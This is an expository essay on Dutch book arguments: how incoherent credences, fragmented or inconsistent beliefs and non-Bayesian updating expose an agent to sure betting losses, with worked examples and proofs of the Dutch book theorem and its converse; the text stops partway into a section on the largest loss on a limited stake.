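# How inconsistent beliefs and non-Bayesian updating make an agent exploitable

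## Credences, bets and the Bayesian standard

An agent believes there is a 51% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 51% chance that it won't. The agent therefore pays 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent spends $1.02 to get back $1 and loses two cents whether or not it rains.

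Philosophers call such a combination of bets a Dutch book. William Talbott gives this example, with its two prices of 51 cents, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2008 supplement to an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology. The bookmaker who sells the bets can profit without forecasting the weather, just by noticing that the agent's two prices add up to more than $1.

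Cases like this are the basis of Dutch book arguments for probabilism, the view that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. Related arguments are meant to show that an agent who learns something new should revise its degrees of belief by a formula that goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. Together, the two conclusions make up the Bayesian standard for beliefs. Philosophers, statisticians and economists rely on this standard, though how much the betting arguments support it is still disputed.

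### Credences, tickets and prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with credence 0.8 that a shop is open has some doubt, and the number measures how much. An all-out belief has no degree; it is simply holding a claim to be true. All-out beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be true together, and whether they can is a question of logic alone. Credences need some other test of whether they fit together, because a credence of 0.51, for example, is neither true nor false.

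Here, a ticket is a bet that pays $1 if a stated claim is true and nothing otherwise. An agent's price for a ticket is the amount at which it will either buy or sell the ticket. Dutch book arguments usually equate this price with the agent's credence in the claim. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent will buy the ticket at or below its price and sell it at or above that price, and is equally willing to do either at exactly that price.

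The reason for equating the two is a short calculation. Suppose the agent has credence q in some claim and buys the ticket for q dollars. If the claim is true it gains 1 − q, and if the claim is false it loses q. Weighting the gain by q and the loss by 1 − q gives

q(1 − q) − (1 − q)q = 0,

so the ticket is a fair bet in the sense that its expected value is zero. A lower price would make buying attractive, a higher one selling. Larger bets work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the full entry that shares its title with Talbott's supplement, describes a bet that pays S dollars and costs qS, where S is the stake and q the betting quotient. A ticket is just such a bet with a stake of $1.

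This account is idealised. An agent that is short of cash or dislikes gambling may turn down a ticket at a price equal to its credence, so we can't infer much about its beliefs from the refusal.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money in every possible outcome. Such a loss is called a sure loss, though it occurs only if both sides place and settle the bets. An agent open to a Dutch book is exploitable, even if it loses nothing because it never meets a bookmaker or walks away from one.

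### The laws of probability

A probability function P assigns a number to every claim in some collection and obeys three axioms.

1. **Non-negativity.** No claim has a probability below zero: P(A) ≥ 0.
2. **Normalization.** A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1: if A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
3. **Finite additivity.** If A and B cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

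The remaining laws follow. "Rain" and "no rain" cannot both be true, so by additivity the probability of "rain or no rain" is the sum of their probabilities. "Rain or no rain" is a tautology, so that sum must be 1. The same reasoning gives P(not A) = 1 − P(A) for any A. The agent with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 violates this law by 0.02, so it loses $0.02 on a pair of $1 tickets.

The calculation that made a ticket fair at price q gave the losing case a weight of 1 − q, which assumes that the agent's credence in "not A" is 1 − q. This is false of the agent in the example, whose credences in rain and no rain are both 0.51. With those credences, the rain ticket at 51 cents has an expected value of about minus one cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Hedden with pointing out this assumption, and grants that the premise linking credences to fair prices already contains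 much of what the probabilist wants to prove.

Authors also differ over how much the normalization axiom should cover. The version above covers only tautologies, the truths of propositional logic. "If Ann is tall, then somebody is tall" is a truth of logic but not a tautology in this narrow sense, because its truth depends on the meaning of "somebody". "Nothing is both red and green all over" is a necessary truth but arguably not a truth of logic at all. An agent that satisfies the narrow axiom could still have a credence of 0.9 in either sentence, sell tickets on it at 90 cents, and be certain to lose 10 cents on each ticket. Some authors therefore require probability 1 for all logical truths, and others for all necessary truths, though an agent has to know more to satisfy a wider axiom.

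Credences are coherent when they agree with at least one probability function. More than one may fit, because most agents have credences in only some of the claims they could consider. For example, an agent with credence 0.3 that it will rain, 0.5 that it will rain or snow, and no opinion about snow by itself is coherent, because many probability functions match those two numbers. Suppose the agent instead had credence 0.5 in rain and 0.3 in rain or snow. Either credence would be coherent alone, but no probability function fits both, because "snow without rain" would need a probability of −0.2 and probabilities can't be negative. Bruno de Finetti proved that betting prices that agree with no probability function are exploitable.

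### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The axioms concern credences held at one time. To say how credences should change, Bayesians use conditional probability, the probability of A on the supposition that E is true. The ratio formula defines it:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

Suppose an agent has credence 1/5 that it will snow overnight, 1/5 that the morning train will be late, and 1/10 that both will happen. (The numbers come from Talbott's supplement, which uses them for different events.) The probability axioms then determine what credence the agent should have in every other combination of snow and a late train.

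| | Train late | Train on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/5 |
| No snow | 1/10 | 7/10 | 4/5 |
| Total | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 |

Given snow, the probability that the train is late is 1/10 divided by 1/5, which is 1/2. In the table, the agent crosses out the bottom row and scales up the top row until it adds up to 1, keeping its proportions the same.

Bayes' rule is a rearrangement of the ratio formula:

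P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E).

Bayes' theorem is useful when the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis is easier to find than the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Half the cases in which the train is late are without snow, so P(no snow | late) = 1/2. If the agent looks out in the morning and sees no snow, it multiplies this by its prior credence of 1/5 in a late train and divides by the 4/5 probability of no snow. The result is 1/8, which matches the bottom row of the table. The agent's credence in a late train will therefore rise from 1/5 to 1/2 if there is snow and fall to 1/8 if there is none. Weighted by the probabilities of snow and no snow, these credences add up to 1/10 + 1/10 = 1/5, the agent's original credence. The agent may expect to change its mind, but it cannot expect to become more confident, on average, that the train will be late.

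So far this is arithmetic about a single probability function and does not involve time. Conditionalization is the further principle that an agent who learns E should take as its new credence in A its old credence in A given E. People often call this "updating by Bayes' rule", which is harmless as long as one remembers that an agent could accept every theorem of probability and still not conditionalize. Suppose that on seeing snow the agent moved its credence in a late train to 6/10 instead of 1/2, and its credence in a punctual one to 4/10. Its credences would be coherent both the night before and in the morning, and only the change between them would violate the standard. The principle applies only when E is exactly what the agent has learned, and the agent has learned it with certainty. An agent that glimpses something white through a dirty window has not learned that it snowed, so it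 would be a mistake to conditionalize on "it snowed".

### What the Bayesian standard requires and what it leaves open

The Bayesian standard is thus that one probability function should describe an agent's credences at each time, and that the agent should update them by conditionalization. *Bayesian Epistemology*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, treats these as the subject's two core norms. It then discusses questions on which Bayesians disagree, including what else coherence might require and which probability function an agent should start from.

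One disputed addition is countable additivity, which extends the additivity axiom from two incompatible claims, and by repetition any finite number, to an endless list of them. If a process picks a whole number at random and favours none, an agent that wants to treat all the numbers alike cannot give each the same positive credence, because enough of them would add up to more than 1. It has to give each number 0 and give 1 to the claim that some number comes up. Finite additivity permits this, but countable additivity rules it out, since an endless sum of zeros is still zero. Many people think a Dutch book argument establishes countable additivity as a condition of coherence, but de Finetti disagreed. According to Howson (2008), in *De finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence*, he rejected the principle because it conflicted with his views about how far a genuine requirement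 of consistency can reach.

Another addition, regularity, requires an agent to give every possible claim a credence above 0. Its appeal comes from how conditionalization treats credences of 0. If P(A) is 0, then P(A and E) is 0, and so is P(A | E) for any evidence E with positive credence. Learning such evidence therefore can never raise the agent's credence in A. If the agent instead learns something to which it gave credence 0, the ratio formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Regularity avoids both problems, but the agent with the random whole number cannot satisfy it without favouring some numbers over others. The standard as described here includes neither principle.

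The Bayesian standard also doesn't require an agent to be right. An agent with credence 0.99 that the Earth is flat and 0.01 that it is not satisfies all three axioms, as does an agent with those numbers reversed. Conditionalization will not necessarily bring the two into agreement, because each interprets the evidence using its own starting credences. Incoherent credences can even be closer to the truth than coherent ones. If it rains tomorrow, an agent with credence 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain will have been closer to the truth about rain than a coherent agent with credence 0.01 in rain.

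That second agent may well lose more money. A bettor who knows the climate can profit by selling it dry-weather tickets at 99 cents every day, even though the agent makes a cent on dry days. The bettor needs to know something about the weather to do this, whereas someone constructing a Dutch book needs to know only the agent's prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes that a Dutch book reveals a defect internal to the agent, unlike a loss to somebody with better information.

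### Ramsey and de Finetti

The argument has two independent origins. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and presented it to the university's Moral Sciences Club. It was published in 1931, after his death. In *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, Galavotti credits the essay with the first definition of probability as degree of belief and names only one precursor, Émile Borel's 1924 review of John Maynard Keynes's treatise on probability.

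Later writers have built a great deal on Ramsey's betting argument, but it takes up little of his essay. He mainly sets out axioms for rational preferences between options and argues that anyone who satisfies them can be represented as having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. He says that anyone who breaks those laws is inconsistent and will choose differently depending on how the options are worded. He then adds that such a person "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor", but does not develop the remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its brevity has led to much confusion about what he meant to prove.

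De Finetti made bets central in *La prévision* (1937). He identified degrees of belief directly with betting quotients, whereas Ramsey had derived them from preferences, and he called them coherent when nobody could make a book against them. Later authors often use "coherent", as above, to mean that degrees of belief agree with the laws of probability, and de Finetti's theorem justifies moving from one meaning to the other.

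Both men used bets to defend the laws that govern credences at a single time. The betting argument for conditionalization came decades later, when Paul Teller reported it and credited it to David Lewis.

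## Treating a claim as both true and false

An agent that is certain of a claim P has credence 1 in it, and will pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if P is true. If the agent is also certain of not-P, it will pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if P is false. A bookmaker can therefore sell it both tickets for $2. Only one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses $1 whether or not P is true.

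| | Gain on the P ticket | Gain on the not-P ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is true | $0 | −$1 | −$1 |
| P is false | −$1 | $0 | −$1 |

The agent sees nothing wrong with either purchase, since each looks like swapping a dollar for a certain dollar. The bookmaker must assume that exactly one of the two claims is true, which does not hold in some logics, and that the agent's prices equal its credences. Brian Hedden describes an agent that uses its credences in both P and not-P to calculate a ticket's expected value. Such an agent would refuse to pay $1 for either ticket.

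### Credences that do not add up to 1

Few people are certain of both a claim and its negation, but a smaller conflict is enough to guarantee a loss, as with the two rain tickets at 51 cents. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani (2015) gives the similar example of Alan, who has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are, and so loses ten pence on a pair of £1 tickets. She imagines a bookmaker who can see Alan's credences and the logical structure of his sentences, but doesn't know what "whales" or "mammals" means. This bookmaker can still make the ten pence, because one sentence is the negation of the other.

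Let p be an agent's credence in P and q its credence in not-P. If p + q is greater than 1, the bookmaker sells the agent both tickets, and the agent loses p + q − 1 dollars. If p + q is less than 1, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the agent. The agent receives p + q dollars and pays $1 on whichever claim is true, so it loses 1 − (p + q) dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that swapping buyer and seller also works against other violations of additivity.

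For example, a juror might find the case for a defendant's guilt weak and the case for his innocence not much better, and so have credence 0.3 in guilt and 0.4 in innocence. The juror would sell the two tickets for $0.70 and then owe $1. An agent with credence 0 in both claims would give both tickets away and owe $1, so rejecting a claim and its negation loses as much money as accepting both. Both agents differ from an undecided juror, who could have credence 0.5 in guilt and 0.5 in innocence, which no bookmaker could exploit.

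We can check this for any pair of credences that add up to 1. Suppose the agent buys x tickets on P and y tickets on not-P, where a negative number means that it sells them. Its net gain is

(x − y)(1 − p) if P is true, and −(x − y)p if P is false.

These can't both be negative. If the agent buys more tickets on P than on not-P, it loses nothing when P is true, and if it buys fewer, it loses nothing when P is false.

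### Different prices in different settings

People who treat a claim as both true and false usually rely on it in some settings and on its negation in others, rather than asserting both at once. Suppose an agent has credence 0.2 in P and 0.8 in not-P at work, but 0.9 in P and 0.1 in not-P at home. Its credences add up to 1 in both places, so a bookmaker who met it only at work could not exploit it. But a bookmaker who visits both places can buy a ticket that pays $1 if P is true from the agent for $0.20 at work, then sell it an identical ticket for $0.90 at home. The payouts cancel if P is true and neither ticket pays if P is false, so the agent loses $0.70 either way.

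In *Logic for equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described a conflict of this sort among his own beliefs. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the train tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the street and the tracks were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. On Nassau Street, the man points across the road when asked the way north, and on the train he points along the tracks. To walk between the street and the tracks, he sets off at right angles to whichever he is leaving. Egan argues that a single, inconsistent set of beliefs would explain this poorly. The man doesn't choose directions at random or start reading about strange geometries, and it's hard to say how someone would act if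 they always treated Princeton as having an impossible layout. He acts sensibly on one consistent picture of the town when he is on the street, and on a different one when he is on the train.

Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were fragmented, so that the whole body "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer. Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's revision of the metaphor, in which a believer has an atlas and steers by different pages on different occasions. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, one for each choice condition. The agent with different prices at home and at work has two such functions. Each is coherent, and the agent is exploitable only because a bookmaker can trade with the agent in both places.

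The settings can occur at the same time. Egan adapts Robert Stalnaker's example of a chess player who plays shrewdly but cannot put his strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player wins his own game while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. One set of beliefs guides his moves and another guides what he says.

Selling a ticket cheaply and buying it back at a higher price isn't always a sign of fragmentation, though. Mahtani considers an agent that has credence 0.5 in the morning that the cricket will be cancelled, and 0.75 by lunchtime because dark clouds have gathered. If it sells a ticket for 50 pence in the morning and buys one for 75 pence at lunch, it loses 25 pence whatever happens to the cricket, even though there may be nothing wrong with its beliefs. To plan these trades, the bookmaker would have to know in the morning that the agent's credence would rise. If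 the sky had cleared and the credence had dropped to 0.25, the agent would have paid only 25 pence for the ticket the bookmaker had bought for 50. Mahtani therefore allows the bookmaker to know an agent's current credences but not its future ones. The fragmented agent is exploitable even with this restriction, because it has both prices from the start.

An agent that treats a claim as both true and false can also lose money without betting against a bookmaker. Suppose a landowner has a field beside a river. When she thinks about her livestock, she is almost certain that the river will flood the field in May, so she pays $9,000 to move the animals to high ground. This will save her $10,000 if the field floods and nothing otherwise. When she thinks about her summer income, she is almost certain that the field will stay dry, so she pays $9,000 to put on a fair there in May. The fair will bring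 in $10,000 if the field is dry and nothing if it floods. She has spent $18,000 and will gain $10,000 in either case, so she would have been $8,000 better off doing neither.

Preparing for both outcomes can be sensible. If the move and the fair had cost $3,000 each, paying for both would have left her $4,000 ahead in either case. Her mistake was to act on two inconsistent estimates of the chance of a flood. Each expense is like paying 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in one of the two outcomes, and no single credence in a flood could justify buying both tickets at that price.

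Such losses are a reason to unify one's beliefs, but Egan thinks that fragmentation can still be more rational for some agents. If an agent forms certain beliefs by an unreliable method and can't stop, it may be better to keep those beliefs in a compartment where they affect only some of its behaviour. In the earlier example, if P is true, as the agent's evidence suggests, the fragmented agent loses 80 cents on the ticket it sells for 20 cents. It makes 10 cents on the ticket it buys for 90 cents, so it loses 70 cents in total. A coherent agent with credence 0.2 in P everywhere would sell the first ticket but not buy the second. The bookmaker could no longer guarantee a profit, but the agent would lose 80 cents.

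Some philosophers doubt that there are any fragments. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that talk of fragments does not pick out anything psychological in the contexts where philosophers usually use it. Egan himself worries that someone who is free to assign a new fragment to every situation could "explain" any behaviour at all, and he thinks the theory must limit how finely it divides fragments. These are serious objections to fragmentation as an explanation of behaviour, but the betting argument doesn't depend on whether fragments exist. The bookmaker needs only an agent that will sell at 20 cents in one setting and buy at 90 cents in another.

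### The lottery and the preface

So far the bookmaker has used the agent's credences to set prices, but all-out beliefs have no obvious prices. Two well-known paradoxes suggest that believing a claim is not enough reason to pay $1 for a ticket on it.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox dates from 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 entries, exactly one of which will win. Each entry has a 0.99 chance of losing, which seems high enough to justify believing that it will lose. An agent that reasons this way believes of each entry that it will lose, but also believes that one of them will win. These 101 beliefs cannot all be true.

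According to Pacuit (2010), in *Rationality*, Kyburg drew attention to a conflict among these principles:

1. It is rational to accept a claim that is very likely to be true.
2. It is not rational to accept a claim that one knows to be inconsistent.
3. If it is rational to accept each of two claims, it is rational to accept their conjunction.

The first principle lets the agent accept separately that each entry will lose. It can then apply the third principle repeatedly to accept that all the entries will lose and that one of them will win, which the second principle forbids.

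The agent's credences are coherent. For each of the 100 entries, it has credence 0.99 that the entry will lose, and it has credence 1 that one will win. These match the probability function that gives each entry a 1 in 100 chance of winning. If a bookmaker sells the agent one ticket per entry at $0.99, each paying $1 if that entry loses, the agent pays $99 and gets back $99, because 99 entries lose. If it treated its all-out beliefs as certainties and paid $1 per ticket, it would pay $100 and still get back $99. The agent believes the same things in both cases, so the sure loss of $1 comes from pricing those beliefs as certainties.

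In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author believes every claim in her new book because she has checked each one carefully. Readers have always found mistakes in her previous books, so she also believes, and writes in the preface, that this one must contain at least one false claim. Makinson concluded that "it is sometimes rational to hold incompatible beliefs".

Suppose the book makes 300 claims and the author has credence 0.99 in each. If she treats them as independent, her credence that they are all true should be 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Her credence in the preface claim should therefore be about 0.95, and with these credences no bookmaker can exploit her. If she instead paid $1 for a ticket on each of the 300 claims and $1 for a ticket on the preface claim, she would spend $301 and get back at most $300, because at least one ticket has to fail.

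Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, reports that Dana Nelkin, Sharon Ryan and Keith DeRose reject Makinson's conclusion, denying that the author is fully justified in believing the individual claims. Peter Klein accepts that the beliefs are rational, provided there are a substantial number of them, and even thinks they do the author credit because they are a sign that she is open to new evidence.

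Lai tries to avoid the conflict by appealing to fragmentation. He argues that an ordinary human author's beliefs do not form a single system, so a requirement that the whole system be consistent doesn't apply to her. He also argues that an ideal reasoner, with all her beliefs in view at once, would not believe the preface claim. Similarly, he says, it would be absurd for someone who had written a book with only two claims, and who clearly remembered both claims and the reasons for them, to add that one of them was false.

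The second part of the argument is doubtful. An author who remembers all her evidence perfectly can still have a credence of only 0.99 in each claim, because the evidence may not be conclusive. With two claims, her credence that at least one is false is about 0.02, which is why the preface would be absurd. With 300 claims, it is about 0.95. The number of claims accounts for the difference, so she can believe her preface without being fragmented. If she were fragmented, and had a high credence that the whole book is true while writing the chapters but a low one while writing the preface, a bookmaker could exploit her after all.

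### Belief as credence above a threshold

Both paradoxes look less strange if an agent can believe something without being certain of it. On the threshold view, believing a claim means having a credence in it of at least t, where t is less than 1 and usually more than 1/2. Philosophers often call this the Lockean thesis. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, traces the idea that one's beliefs should be one's high credences to Kyburg and Richard Foley.

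With a threshold of 0.95, the agent in the lottery believes of each entry that it will lose, and also believes that some entry will win. It does not believe that all the entries will lose, because its credence in that is 0. So the third of Kyburg's principles fails on the threshold view. A coherent agent still can't believe both P and not-P, because its credences in the two add to 1, so they can't both be over 1/2.

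The view also suggests a more reasonable price for a belief. If believing P means having a credence of at least 0.95 in it, the belief alone commits the agent to paying 95 cents for a ticket on P, but not to paying more. Daniel Rothschild used this idea to work out which sets of all-out beliefs are exploitable. He assumed that the agent will buy a ticket at t dollars on any claim it believes, and sell one at t dollars on any claim it doesn't believe, in whatever quantities the bookmaker likes. As Rooyakkers restates the resulting theorem, the agent avoids a Dutch book exactly when some probability function gives at least t to every claim it believes and at most t to every claim it doesn't. The agent doesn't need to have those probabilities as its credences, or to have any credences at all.

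Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose such a probability function exists. Under it, every ticket the agent buys is worth at least the t dollars it pays, and every ticket it sells is worth at most the t dollars it receives. The expected value of all its trades together is therefore zero or more. If the trades lost money in every outcome, their expected value would be negative, so there can be no Dutch book.

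The other half relies on a result in linear algebra called Farkas's lemma. We can make a table with a column for each trade the agent is willing to make and a row for each possible outcome, with the agent's gain or loss in the cells. Either the bookmaker can choose how many of each trade to make so that every row's total is negative, or we can give the rows non-negative weights, not all zero, so that every column's weighted total is zero or more. The first case is a Dutch book. In the second, scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the probability function that the theorem requires.

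The same threshold can come from a concern for accuracy instead of money. Suppose a true belief earns one point and a false belief loses 19. Believing a claim then has a non-negative expected score only when one's credence in it is at least 0.95. Someone who believes both P and not-P is sure to score 1 − 19 = −18, while the 100 beliefs that each entry will lose are sure to score 99 − 19 = 80. According to Rooyakkers, Rothschild also proved that a set of beliefs is open to a Dutch book exactly when some scoring system with the same threshold gives another set of beliefs a higher score in every outcome.

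### Which inconsistent beliefs are exploitable

Whether inconsistent beliefs make an agent exploitable depends partly on how many beliefs it takes to produce the inconsistency. Suppose an agent believes n claims that cannot all be true, and buys a ticket on each for t dollars. It pays nt dollars and gets back at most n − 1, so it is certain to lose whenever nt is greater than n − 1, or equivalently, whenever n is less than 1/(1 − t). With a threshold of 0.95, any inconsistent set of fewer than 20 beliefs is exploitable. Larger sets may be safe, as the lottery beliefs are, but a large set that includes both P and not-P is no safer than the pair by itself. This arithmetic gives some support to Klein's condition that there be a substantial number of beliefs.

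The table gives the results for some of the earlier examples, with a threshold of 0.95 and one ticket on each claim.

| The agent's beliefs | Can they all be true? | Result of the bets |
|---|---|---|
| P, and not-P | No | Buys 2 tickets for $1.90 and loses $0.90 |
| Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton | No | Buys 3 tickets for $2.85 and loses at least $0.85 |
| Of each of 100 entries, that it will lose | No | Buys 100 tickets for $95 and gains $4 |
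| Only that one of the 100 entries will win | Yes | Sells 100 tickets for $95 and loses $4 |

Any two of Lewis's beliefs are consistent, but the full set is exploitable, so checking an agent's beliefs in pairs is not enough. Together they are inconsistent only because of what their words mean. Mahtani counts a set of all-out beliefs as coherent if some interpretation of the non-logical words makes them all true. By this standard, someone who believes that all pencils are fish is deluded but coherent. Lewis's beliefs are coherent too, since they would all be true if "parallel" meant "at right angles". Mahtani's bookmaker, who cannot understand the non-logical words, would have no sure way to profit from them, but a bookmaker who knows what "parallel" means would.

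The agent in the last row loses $4 even though its beliefs are consistent. It takes the cautious way out of the lottery paradox by refusing to believe that any particular entry will lose. The loss comes from Rothschild's assumption that an agent will sell a ticket at the threshold price on anything it doesn't believe. That assumption is open to question, because someone might be 99% confident that entry 1 will lose without believing it, and would then be foolish to sell the ticket for 95 cents. Anyone who withholds belief despite being that confident has already rejected the threshold view.

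If agents can buy tickets but not sell them, the cautious agent is safe. The agent that believes both P and not-P still loses, as does the one with Lewis's three beliefs, because the bookmaker exploits them only by selling them tickets. Keeping the conflicting beliefs in separate fragments doesn't protect an agent if the bookmaker can offer each ticket in a setting where the agent acts on the belief that makes it buy.

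## Which sets of prices can be exploited, and for how much

An agent can be exploitable even if it has no opinion about any claim's negation. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it will rain and be windy. A bookmaker buys a ticket on rain from the agent for $0.30 and sells it a ticket on rain and wind for $0.50, each paying $1 if its claim is true. The agent is down $0.20 and can't win it back, because whenever the ticket it bought pays $1, it owes $1 on the ticket it sold.

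| | Ticket on "A and B", bought for $0.50 | Ticket on A, sold for $0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | +$0.50 | −$0.70 | −$0.20 |
| A true, B false | −$0.50 | −$0.70 | −$1.20 |
| A false | −$0.50 | +$0.30 | −$0.20 |

The mistake is easy to spot when there are only two claims. For longer lists of prices, the Dutch book theorem and its converse provide a general test.

### The Dutch book theorem

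According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves this by giving such a set of bets for violations of each axiom.

An agent that violates non-negativity puts a negative price on some ticket. If the price is −$0.10, the agent will pay a bookmaker 10 cents to take the ticket. It loses the 10 cents in any case, and another $1 if the claim is true. An agent that violates normalization puts a price other than $1 on a ticket that is certain to pay $1 because its claim is a tautology. The bookmaker buys the ticket if the price is below $1 and sells it if the price is above $1, and the agent loses the difference.

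A book against prices that violate additivity uses three tickets. Let H₁ and H₂ be claims that cannot both be true, with prices q₁ and q₂, and let r be the agent's price for a ticket on "H₁ or H₂". If r is less than q₁ + q₂, the bookmaker sells the agent the tickets on H₁ and H₂ and buys the ticket on "H₁ or H₂" from the agent.

| | Agent collects | Agent pays out | Agent's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
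| H₁ true | $1 | $1 | r − q₁ − q₂ |
| H₂ true | $1 | $1 | r − q₁ − q₂ |
| Neither true | $0 | $0 | r − q₁ − q₂ |

The payouts always cancel, so the agent loses the difference between q₁ + q₂ and r. If r is greater than q₁ + q₂, the bookmaker trades in the opposite direction.

The agent with the rain tickets has made a mistake of this kind. A is true in exactly two cases, "A and B" and "A but not B", and for the credences to add up, the second would need a credence of −0.2, like "snow without rain" in the earlier example. If the agent gives it a credence x of zero or more, a bookmaker can sell the agent a ticket on each case, buy a ticket on A from it, and gain exactly 0.2 + x dollars.

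But we had to supply x ourselves. An agent with prices only for A and "A and B" doesn't break any of the three axioms directly, because both prices are between 0 and 1, neither claim is a tautology, and additivity only applies once there is a third price. The axiom-by-axiom proof therefore works best for an agent that has a price for every claim. De Finetti's alternative approach, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* sets out, works for any finite list of claims.

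### Coherent prices as weighted averages

Write 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and always list A first and "A and B" second. There are three possible results:

- (1, 1), if A and B are both true;
- (1, 0), if A is true and B is false;
- (0, 0), if A is false.

The pair (0, 1) is missing because "A and B" can't be true when A is false. The agent's prices form another pair, (0.3, 0.5).

Prices are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the possible results, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. This is because a probability function assigns such weights to the possible outcomes, and the probability of a claim is the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true. If the three results have weights u, v and w, the price of A is u + v and the price of "A and B" is u, so "A and B" can't have a higher price than A. On a graph, the coherent pairs fill a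 triangle whose corners are the three possible results, and (0.3, 0.5) is just outside its longest side.

We can find a book by subtracting the nearest coherent point, (0.4, 0.4), from the agent's prices. We can read the result, (−0.1, 0.1), as a list of trades in which the agent sells a tenth of a ticket on A and buys a tenth of a ticket on "A and B". These are the bets in the first table at a tenth of the size, and they cost the agent at least two cents.

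The same recipe works for any number of claims. Let c be the agent's list of prices, c\* the nearest coherent list, and S = c − c\* the list of trades. If the list of 1s and 0s for some outcome is w, the agent's gain in that outcome is S·(w − c), where the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the products. We can split this into two parts:

S·(w − c) = S·(w − c\*) − S·S.

S·S is a sum of squares, and is positive because c and c\* differ. S·(w − c\*) can't be positive. If it were, moving slightly from c\* towards w would bring us closer to c. But every point between c\* and w is also a weighted average of possible results, so c\* would not have been the nearest one to c. The agent therefore loses at least S·S in every outcome, which in the example is 0.01 + 0.01, or two cents.

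The proof adds up what the agent would pay for each bet separately. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* explicitly assumes the Package Principle, under which an agent should pay for a set of bets the sum of what it should pay for each. An agent that looked at the two rain tickets together might notice the certain loss and refuse to pay the sum of its separate prices.

### The converse theorem

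Incoherent prices can be exploited. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that coherent prices cannot be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Alan Hájek, explains that the betting argument needs this theorem because, if coherent agents were exploitable too, the wish to avoid a sure loss would be no reason to become coherent.

The proof works like the easy half of Rothschild's theorem. If we average the agent's gains from any finite set of bets over the outcomes, using the weights that determine its prices, we get zero, so the agent can't lose in every outcome.

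However, the theorem doesn't protect an agent from every bad set of bets. Suppose our agent now has credence 0.4 in both A and "A and B", which is coherent. It would still buy a ticket on "A and B" for $0.40 and sell one on A for $0.40. Together, these trades lose $1 if A is true and B is false, and break even otherwise, so the agent might lose and can't win. It accepts them because it puts zero weight on a possible outcome, "A but not B". This agent is a counterexample to the stronger converse stated in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, that no coherent agent would accept such a combination. The stronger converse does hold for coherent agents that put some weight on every possible outcome, which is one reason to find regularity attractive.

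Whether a loss counts as sure also depends on which outcomes we list. Suppose someone knows that Paris is in France but has credence 0.9 in it, and sells for 90 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it's true. They will lose 10 cents, and anyone who knows where Paris is can predict the loss. But the price is coherent if we include outcomes in which Paris is somewhere else. One response in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to count only losses that don't depend on contingent facts. Another is to count only losses that someone could inflict by following a mechanical formula.

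The theorem covers only a finite number of bets placed at one time. Suppose a whole number is drawn, and an agent gives each number a credence of 0. The agent would give away a $1 ticket on every number, and then owe $1 on whichever one was drawn. Its prices obey finite additivity, so only an infinite set of bets can exploit it. An agent whose credences are coherent both before and after it learns something may also be exploitable, by a combination of bets placed before and after.

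These cases leave defenders of the betting argument with two options. The first is to count every kind of book, but then obeying the basic axioms is not enough to make an agent safe, and the converse theorem gives a weaker reason to obey them than it seemed to. The second is to count only finite books at a single time. Obeying the axioms is then enough, but defenders need a reason to ignore the other kinds of book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a reason would undermine the Dutch book arguments that many of them also use for countable additivity and conditionalization. The first option seems better. Coherent agents avoid a whole class of losses that incoherent ones don't, which can count in favour of coherence even if avoiding the remaining losses takes further requirements.

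### The largest loss on a limited stake

Under the theorem, prices are either exploitable or not, but exploitable agents can differ greatly in how inconsistent their credences are. If an agent has credence 0.3 in A, a credence of 0.5 in "A and B" is too high, and so is 0.31, but 0.31 does not seem as bad.

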